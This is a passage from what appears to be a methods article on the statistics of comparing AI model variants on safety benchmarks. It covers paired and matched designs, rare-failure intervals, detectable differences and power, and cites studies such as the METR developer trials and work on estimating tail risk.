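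To calculate a confidence interval from matched pairs, the team takes the difference between the two items' results in each pair. The estimate is the mean of these differences, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of pairs. The interval extends on each side of the estimate by the standard error times a multiplier from the *t* distribution. This multiplier grows as the degrees of freedom fall. An unpaired comparison of *N* items has *N* − 2 degrees of freedom, but a paired one has only *N*/2 − 1, because each pair supplies a single difference.

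Pairing therefore has to reduce the variance enough to offset the larger multiplier. The last column shows how good a difficulty score must be for the paired interval to be narrower than the interval from a plain random split. These thresholds assume close matches and the running example's response noise.

| Items | Multiplier without pairs | Multiplier with pairs | *R*² needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
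| 10 | 2.31 | 2.78 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 2.10 | 2.26 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 2.01 | 2.06 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 2.01 | 0.04 |

With 50 items or more, almost any useful score is good enough for matching items in pairs. With 20 or fewer, a team with a weak score would do better to form a few larger groups, or to assign items at random and adjust for the score by regression. Regression with a single common slope uses one degree of freedom, while pairing uses half of them.

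### When failures are rare

The *t* multiplier allows for uncertainty in the standard error, but it does not help when the standard error is badly wrong, as often happens when there are few failures. If a variant gives no unsafe responses in 50 items, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero and a 95% interval of 0% to 0%.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured how unreliable such intervals are. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies treating an average as normally distributed when the sample is large. The researchers drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 sets of results for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the normal-theory 95% interval for a single model contained it only 92.5%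 of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the observed results, also fell short of 95%.

The recommended interval for a single failure rate is either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. For 0 failures in 50 responses, the Wilson interval is 0% to 7.1%. The Bayesian method starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely. After *m* unsafe responses out of *n*, the rate has a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + *m* and 1 + *n* − *m*, as if the team had seen one extra unsafe response and one extra safe one.

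Bowyer and colleagues recommend the same Bayesian approach for two models that answered different questions. The computer draws a few thousand pairs of failure rates, one from each model's distribution, and takes the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. Suppose A fails none of its 50 items and B fails 4 of its 50. The normal-theory interval for the difference in failure rates is 0.5 to 15.5 points, so the difference looks significant. The Bayesian interval runs from about −0.2 to 17 points and just includes zero. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.12, though Bowyer and colleagues consider that test too cautious in small samples. The Bayesian calculation also gives a 97% probability that B's true failure rate is higher, which may be more useful to a team that has to choose one of the models.

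Those calculations apply to a plain random split with one response per item. For models that answered the same questions, Bowyer and colleagues offer a paired version that allows for correlated results. It should also suit matched pairs, since it only needs the pairs of results to be independent of each other.

Combining the Bayesian method with post-stratification can distort the results when topics are small. If a team applies the method separately to ten topics with five items per variant in each, every variant gets ten imaginary unsafe responses in addition to its 50 real responses. In the running example, only seven or eight of those 50 would be unsafe, so the imaginary unsafe responses would outnumber the real ones and pull every topic's rate towards 50%. Using a few broad groups instead avoids most of this distortion.

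### A trial that split tasks between working with and without AI

A developer cannot fix the same bug from scratch twice, so an experiment on how AI tools affect programming speed has to split its tasks between conditions, much as a lone red-teamer has to split items between model variants. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial, run at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and a simulated coin flip decided for each task whether they could use AI.

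The researchers first used block randomization, which balances the groups within blocks of tasks, to gain statistical power. They stopped after 25 tasks because the developers' task lists were too short. A coin flip doesn't require a list because it can assign each task as it arrives.

They made up for the lost balance in the analysis. Before each coin flip, the developer had forecast how long the task would take with and without AI. The researchers then fitted

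log(time) = *α* + *β* × (1 if AI was allowed, otherwise 0) + *δ* × log(forecast without AI),

where *e*^*β* − 1 is the proportional change in time due to AI. The forecasts served as a difficulty score, and because they came before the assignment, it could not have influenced them.

Random assignment put 136 tasks in the AI group and 110 in the group without AI. Developers had expected that, without AI, tasks in the first group would take an average of 116 minutes and those in the second 106, so the AI group's tasks were expected to take nearly 10% longer even without AI. After adjustment, AI made the work 19% slower. Other estimates, including a simple ratio of average times, were similar, so the imbalance does not explain the result. Leaving out the 25 block-randomized tasks gave a slowdown of 20%.

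A second experiment began in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers, but it had a problem that no analysis could fix. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that a growing number of developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who took part chose which tasks to submit, and in a survey by METR (2026), 30% to 50% of developers said they had held some back because they did not want to do them without AI.

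In the new estimates, developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, but both intervals included no change. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger, because the missing tasks are the ones developers expected AI to help with most.

Random assignment does not correct for tasks that developers withhold. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would halve the time for three of them and make no difference to the other seven. AI would then save 15% of the time over all ten tasks. If the developer submits only the seven, the trial will find no effect on average, however many such developers it recruits. Matching would make the two groups of submitted tasks more alike, and regression would correct for the remaining differences, but the three withheld tasks would still be missing from both groups.

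Some developers also left tasks unfinished when the coin flip had ruled out AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. This is a different fault because it removes tasks from only one group, which makes the groups themselves differ. Adjusting for the forecasts could correct part of it if the unfinished tasks were simply the ones developers had expected to take longest.

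One way to prevent people from choosing tasks is to give everyone the same one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and spent eight hours of active work speeding up the same fine-tuning script. Participants using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those using Opus 4.6 reached in eight. However, the result covers only one task.

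The same problem can arise in safety benchmarks before anyone draws a split. Suppose B's developers persuade the team that the ten self-harm items are badly worded, and the team drops them. In the earlier example, B was 5.5 points worse than A entirely because of those items, so the expected difference on the remaining 90 is zero. A matched split would show no difference, and neither would a crossed design that gave both variants all 90 items. The team should settle its item list before anyone sees how either variant responds, and report every item it removes later and why.

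## Error and detectable differences under each design

In the running example, changing the design reduces the standard error of the comparison from 7.0 percentage points to 2.7. The calculations below assume that the team wants to know which variant fails less often on these 100 items alone. The variance of the observed difference then has two parts, one from which items each variant answers and one from response noise. Earlier sections derived the first part for each design. A run is one response to one item.

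| Design | Runs | Item variance | Response noise | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 100 | 0.342/100 = 0.00342 | 4 × 0.0375/100 = 0.00150 | √0.00492 = 7.0 points |
| Matched split, *R*² = 0.7 | 100 | 0.3 × 0.342/100 = 0.00103 | 0.00150 | √0.00253 = 5.0 points |
| Both variants on a random half | 100 | 0.018/100 = 0.00018 | 0.00150 | √0.00168 = 4.1 points |
| Both variants on every item | 200 | 0 | 2 × 0.0375/100 = 0.00075 | √0.00075 = 2.7 points |

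The first three designs use the same number of responses and have the same response noise. Matching removes 70% of the random split's item variance, and giving both variants the same 50 items removes 95%. The 70% figure assumes an *R*² of 0.7, which is generous, since the base-model score in the earlier example could reach at most 0.64.

The last design uses twice as many runs, but a split with the same number of runs would still be less precise. With two responses per item, the standard error is 6.5 points for a random split and 4.2 for a matched one. Even the matched split, with 200 runs, would be slightly less precise than 50 shared items with 100 runs.

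### Smallest detectable differences

Suppose the team uses a two-sided test at the 5% level and wants an 80% chance of a significant result. The true difference then has to be at least

(1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.80 × standard error.

The usual threshold for significance is 1.96, and the 0.84 puts the true difference far enough above that threshold for 80% of results to exceed it. The table gives the standard error in points, with the smallest detectable difference in brackets.

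| Items in the list | Random split | Matched split, *R*² = 0.7 | Both variants on a random half | Both variants on every item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.9 (27.8) | 7.1 (19.9) | 5.8 (16.2) | 3.9 (10.9) |
| 100 | 7.0 (19.7) | 5.0 (14.1) | 4.1 (11.5) | 2.7 (7.7) |
| 200 | 5.0 (13.9) | 3.6 (10.0) | 2.9 (8.1) | 1.9 (5.4) |
| 400 | 3.5 (9.8) | 2.5 (7.0) | 2.0 (5.7) | 1.4 (3.8) |

A team can detect smaller differences by running both variants on all of a 100-item list than by randomly splitting a 400-item list between them, and it needs half as many runs. To detect a 5-point difference, the team would need about 1,540 runs for a random split, 790 for a matched split, 530 for both variants on a random half and 470 for both variants on every item.

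These figures assume that the two failure rates average 15%, so a 19.7-point difference means rates of roughly 5% and 25%. If the safer variant instead fails 15% of the time, the other would have to fail about 39% of the time for a random split of 100 items to detect the difference reliably, based on the ordinary formula for two proportions.

The figures for the last design are also slightly optimistic. As with Neyman's estimate for a split, the standard error that a team can calculate from one response per item includes the variance of the item-by-item differences, which adds 0.018/100 to the squared standard error under every design. When both variants answer every item, this raises the reported standard error from 2.7 points to 3.0 and the smallest detectable difference from 7.7 to 8.5. For the other designs, the smallest detectable difference rises by at most about 0.6 points.

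Claims about similar requests beyond the list need the larger standard error. Wang thinks evaluators should nearly always use it. He considers it appropriate to ignore the choice of questions only when those exact questions are the goal, as in a driving test whose questions are public. A fixed set of requests that a product must refuse would also qualify, but most safety benchmarks are meant to represent a wider population of requests. The distinction matters more when different items are hard for different variants. At an item correlation of 0.5, with both variants run on all 100 items, the standard error is 2.7 points for the list and 4.1 for the wider population.

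### When a matched split beats sharing half the items

Because response noise is equal at equal cost, the choice between a matched split and a shared random half depends only on the item variances. With the same spread of failure rates *S*² for both variants, the matched split is more precise if

(1 − *R*²) × 2*S*²(1 + *r*)/*N* < 2*S*²(1 − *r*)/*N*.

The spread and the number of items cancel, leaving

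*R*² > 2*r*/(1 + *r*).

The difficulty score needs an *R*² above 0.95 when *r* = 0.9 and above 0.67 when *r* = 0.5. These thresholds don't depend on whether the claim concerns the list or a wider population, or on how many responses the team collects per item, provided both designs use the same number.

A base model's score is unlikely to pass this threshold. Suppose each variant's failure rate on an item is the base model's rate plus a change from fine-tuning, and the two variants' changes are equally variable and unrelated to each other or to the base rate. Sharing items cancels the base rate and leaves the difference between the two changes, while perfect matching on the base rate leaves the sum of the two changes. Because the changes are unrelated, their sum and difference have the same variance. The two designs therefore tie, and the *R*² of the base model's true rates exactly equals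 the threshold, 2*r*/(1 + *r*). Any error in measuring those rates makes sharing the better choice.

If both variants were tuned on some of the same data, part of the change from the base model is probably common to both. Testing both variants on the same items also cancels that common part, while matching items on the base model's score does not. Matching would give a smaller error than sharing items only if the base model's score predicted the changes, or if one variant became safer on the items where the other became less safe.

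Computing the score may also require extra runs. Generating five base-model responses per item adds 500 runs to a 100-run comparison, whereas testing both variants on every item would add only 100. Matching makes sense when the score already exists from earlier testing, or when human attacks are expensive and model runs are cheap.

### How the ranking changes

The next table varies the item correlation and the quality of the score, with 100 items and 100 runs. All other settings match the running example.

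| Item correlation *r* | Random split | Matched, *R*² = 0.4 | Matched, *R*² = 0.7 | Both variants on a random half | *R*² needed for matching to win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.7 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 6.2 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 5.6 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.1 | 0.95 |

Matching on a good score begins to outperform the shared half at a correlation of about 0.5, but only by a tenth of a point. A team that is unsure of its item correlation therefore risks little by sharing items. With a weak score and a high correlation, matching is nearly two points worse than the shared half. Giving both variants all 100 items yields 2.7 points for a claim about the list, which is lower than every figure in the table.

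At *r* = 0.9, collecting more responses per item leaves the ranking of the designs unchanged but widens the gaps between them. With ten responses per item, the standard errors for the four designs are 6.0, 3.4, 1.8 and 0.9 points. In an example from Miller with 198 shared questions, going from one response to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 12.9 points to 6.8. These figures use the correct covariance, whereas Miller reports 13.2 and 7.5.

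*The Instability of Safety* (2025) recommends at least three responses per prompt. It compared small samples of Llama 3.1 8B's responses with the majority verdict over 20 runs, and found that a single response agreed with the majority for 92.5% of prompts and three responses for 95%. This is a good reason to repeat items when classifying each one as safe or unsafe. To compare failure rates, a team should average the responses instead of taking a majority, which would count an item that fails 40% of the time as safe. When both variants are tested on all 100 items, collecting three responses per item would lower the smallest detectable difference from 7.7 points to 4.4.

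### How well shared items separate models in practice

To plan a crossed comparison, a team can turn the formula around and ask how many shared items it needs to detect a gap *δ*:

*N*\* = 2.80² × (variance of the item-by-item differences in results) / *δ*².

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, divides a benchmark's actual size by *N*\* and calls the gap between two models unresolved if the result is below 1. For five open-weight models on four capability tests, 11 of 40 gaps were unresolved, including all seven gaps of 2 points or less and four of the ten between 2 and 5 points. Every gap above 5 points was resolved. On MMLU-Pro, four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten were unresolved even with 12,032 questions.

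When this ratio is calculated from an observed gap, it contains the same information as a p-value, as Kotawala acknowledges. A ratio of 1 means that the gap is 2.80 standard errors from zero, so a barely significant result has a ratio of about 0.5. Even if the true gap were exactly the smallest gap that the benchmark can detect, the observed ratio would fall below 1 by chance about half the time. The formula is more useful when the team applies it before a test, to a gap that they have decided would matter.

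Kotawala also found that one shortcut for planning paired comparisons gives only half the required number of questions. The shortcut takes the sample size per group for two independent samples, which several common calculators give, and multiplies it by one minus the correlation to allow for pairing. The result is too small because a difference contains the variance of both models' results. To compare 65% with 60% at a correlation of 0.3, the shortcut gives 515 questions instead of 1,028. This calculation uses the correlation between single responses (0.64 in the running example), not the item correlation (0.9).

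A simpler method uses only *d*, the share of items on which the two systems disagree. The smallest detectable difference on *n* shared items is about 2.80√(*d*/*n*). In the running example, *d* is 9.3%, which gives 8.5 points on 100 items and 27 points on a single topic of ten items. *PolyRoute* uses a stricter 1% significance level, which raises the multiplier to 3.42. With only about 26 items per language, it doesn't rank systems by language.

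Models from different developers tend to disagree on a larger share of items. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), 13 models answered the same 413 questions, and only two of the 12 pairs of models adjacent in the ranking differed significantly. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 42.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.0%. Claude passed 52 questions that GPT-5.5 failed, and GPT-5.5 passed 39 that Claude failed. They therefore disagreed on 22% of the questions, which made the smallest detectable difference about 6.5 points.

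*APEX-Accounting* (2026) separated models much better with only about 160 shared tasks. Of its 36 gaps between models, 34 were significant after correction for multiple tests, including three of less than 4 points. Many of the models were far apart in score, but the scores were also more precise. The two non-significant gaps had standard errors of about 2 points, roughly half what pass-or-fail scoring would give if models disagreed on a quarter of the tasks. The benchmark's measure, Mean Criteria@3, appears to average partial credit over three attempts. A safety team that cares about partial harm could similarly score each response by the share of items it triggers on a harm checklist.

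Differences between models are harder to generalise when they are concentrated in particular subjects. The fourth and fifth models on MMLU-Pro were 6.6 points apart, which should take only 432 questions to detect. But the gap came mostly from particular subjects, and allowing for this raised Kotawala's estimate of the number of questions needed to 13,621. Fine-tuning that damages performance on one topic would cause the same problem. A team can measure such damage precisely on its own list, but extra items on that topic give little evidence about topics the list leaves out.

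### When failures are rare

All of these calculations assume enough unsafe responses to compare. With 50 items per variant, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.056 for 5 unsafe responses against 0, and 0.027 for 6 against 0. McNemar's exact test also requires at least six discordant items to reach the 5% level. A comparison with fewer than six unsafe responses in total therefore cannot reach that level with either test, whether the team splits, matches or shares its items. If one variant fails 1% of the time and the other 0.5%, running both on all 100 items produces an average of 1.5 unsafe responses in total.

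Kaur simulated 8,000 comparisons per suite size to estimate how often existing suites would detect that same halving, from 1% to 0.5%. The simulations used assumed failure rates and a one-sided test at the 5% level.

| Suite | Prompts per model | Chance of detecting the difference |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% |

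Each model would need about 3,679 prompts for 80% power with a one-sided test, or 4,670 with a two-sided test. XSTest measures needless refusals and SafetyBench measures multiple-choice knowledge, so only their sizes are relevant here.

These figures assume that each model answers a separate sample of prompts. A random split of HarmBench would leave 200 prompts per model, so power would be lower than the table shows. The test also reaches significance too easily when failures are this rare. With 400 prompts per model, 3 failures against 0 counts as significant, although if two models were equally safe, three failures would all fall on a given one about one time in eight.

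Giving both models the same prompts helps to a limited extent, depending on how much their failures overlap. In the best case, the safer model fails only on prompts that the other also fails. By Kotawala's formula, a two-sided test then needs about 1,560 shared prompts, which would produce 7.8 disagreements on average, all in the same direction. If the models' failures are unrelated, it needs 4,670 shared prompts, the same number per model as with separate samples. With HarmBench's 400 prompts, even the best case would produce only two disagreements on average, and the chance of reaching the six that McNemar's exact test requires is below 2%.

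Failure rates near 1% are realistic for current models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports unsafe responses to 5.33% of single harmful requests without a system prompt, and to 0.47% with its consumer app's system prompt. With 100 shared items, an exact test would detect this more than tenfold reduction at most 36% of the time. About 160 items would be enough in the best case.

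If a variant fails on almost no items, a team can still report an upper limit on its failure rate. If it gives no unsafe responses to 100 independently sampled items, the one-sided 95% upper limit is about 3%. Kaur distinguishes bounding one model's failure rate from comparing two models, which usually needs far more prompts.

Using harder items is the most direct way to improve the comparison. Detecting a drop in failure rate from 20% to 10% takes between about 70 and 200 shared items, depending on how much the variants' failures overlap. Attacks can raise failure rates to these levels, but Kaur warns that an attack that works equally well on safe and unsafe models provides no evidence about which is which. A comparison under attack also measures something different from a comparison on plain requests.

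The measured failure rate depends on the scoring rule. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) scored responses to ForbiddenQuestions prompts with the rules of several benchmarks. ForbiddenQuestions' own rule marked 97.4% of responses unsafe, while the others marked about 45%, 35%, 29% and 12%. Models are as hard to distinguish under a rule that flags almost every response as under one that flags almost none. A team should therefore choose its rule for the harm it wants to measure, then calculate power at the failure rate that rule produces.

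Sampling many responses per item can reveal failures that a single response misses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests. With one response per request, four of the models failed on 0.3% to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 responses per request, those four failed at least once on 17.9% to 74.0%. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B tied at 1.6% with one response but reached 74.0% and 63.9% with 10,000. To reduce the number of samples needed, the researchers draw responses from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweight them by how likely the original model was to produce them. This method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

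In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) compare the failure rates of a base model and its fine-tuned version. In their main example, a coding task with a security flaw to avoid, 2,000 responses per model typically contained no failures, and telling the two models' rates apart took a few hundred thousand responses in total. Their method reverses and exaggerates the effect of fine-tuning until failures become common, then extrapolates back to the original models. It needs both models' full token probabilities. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements, which is accurate enough to reveal a hundredfold reduction in failures but too rough to confirm a halving.
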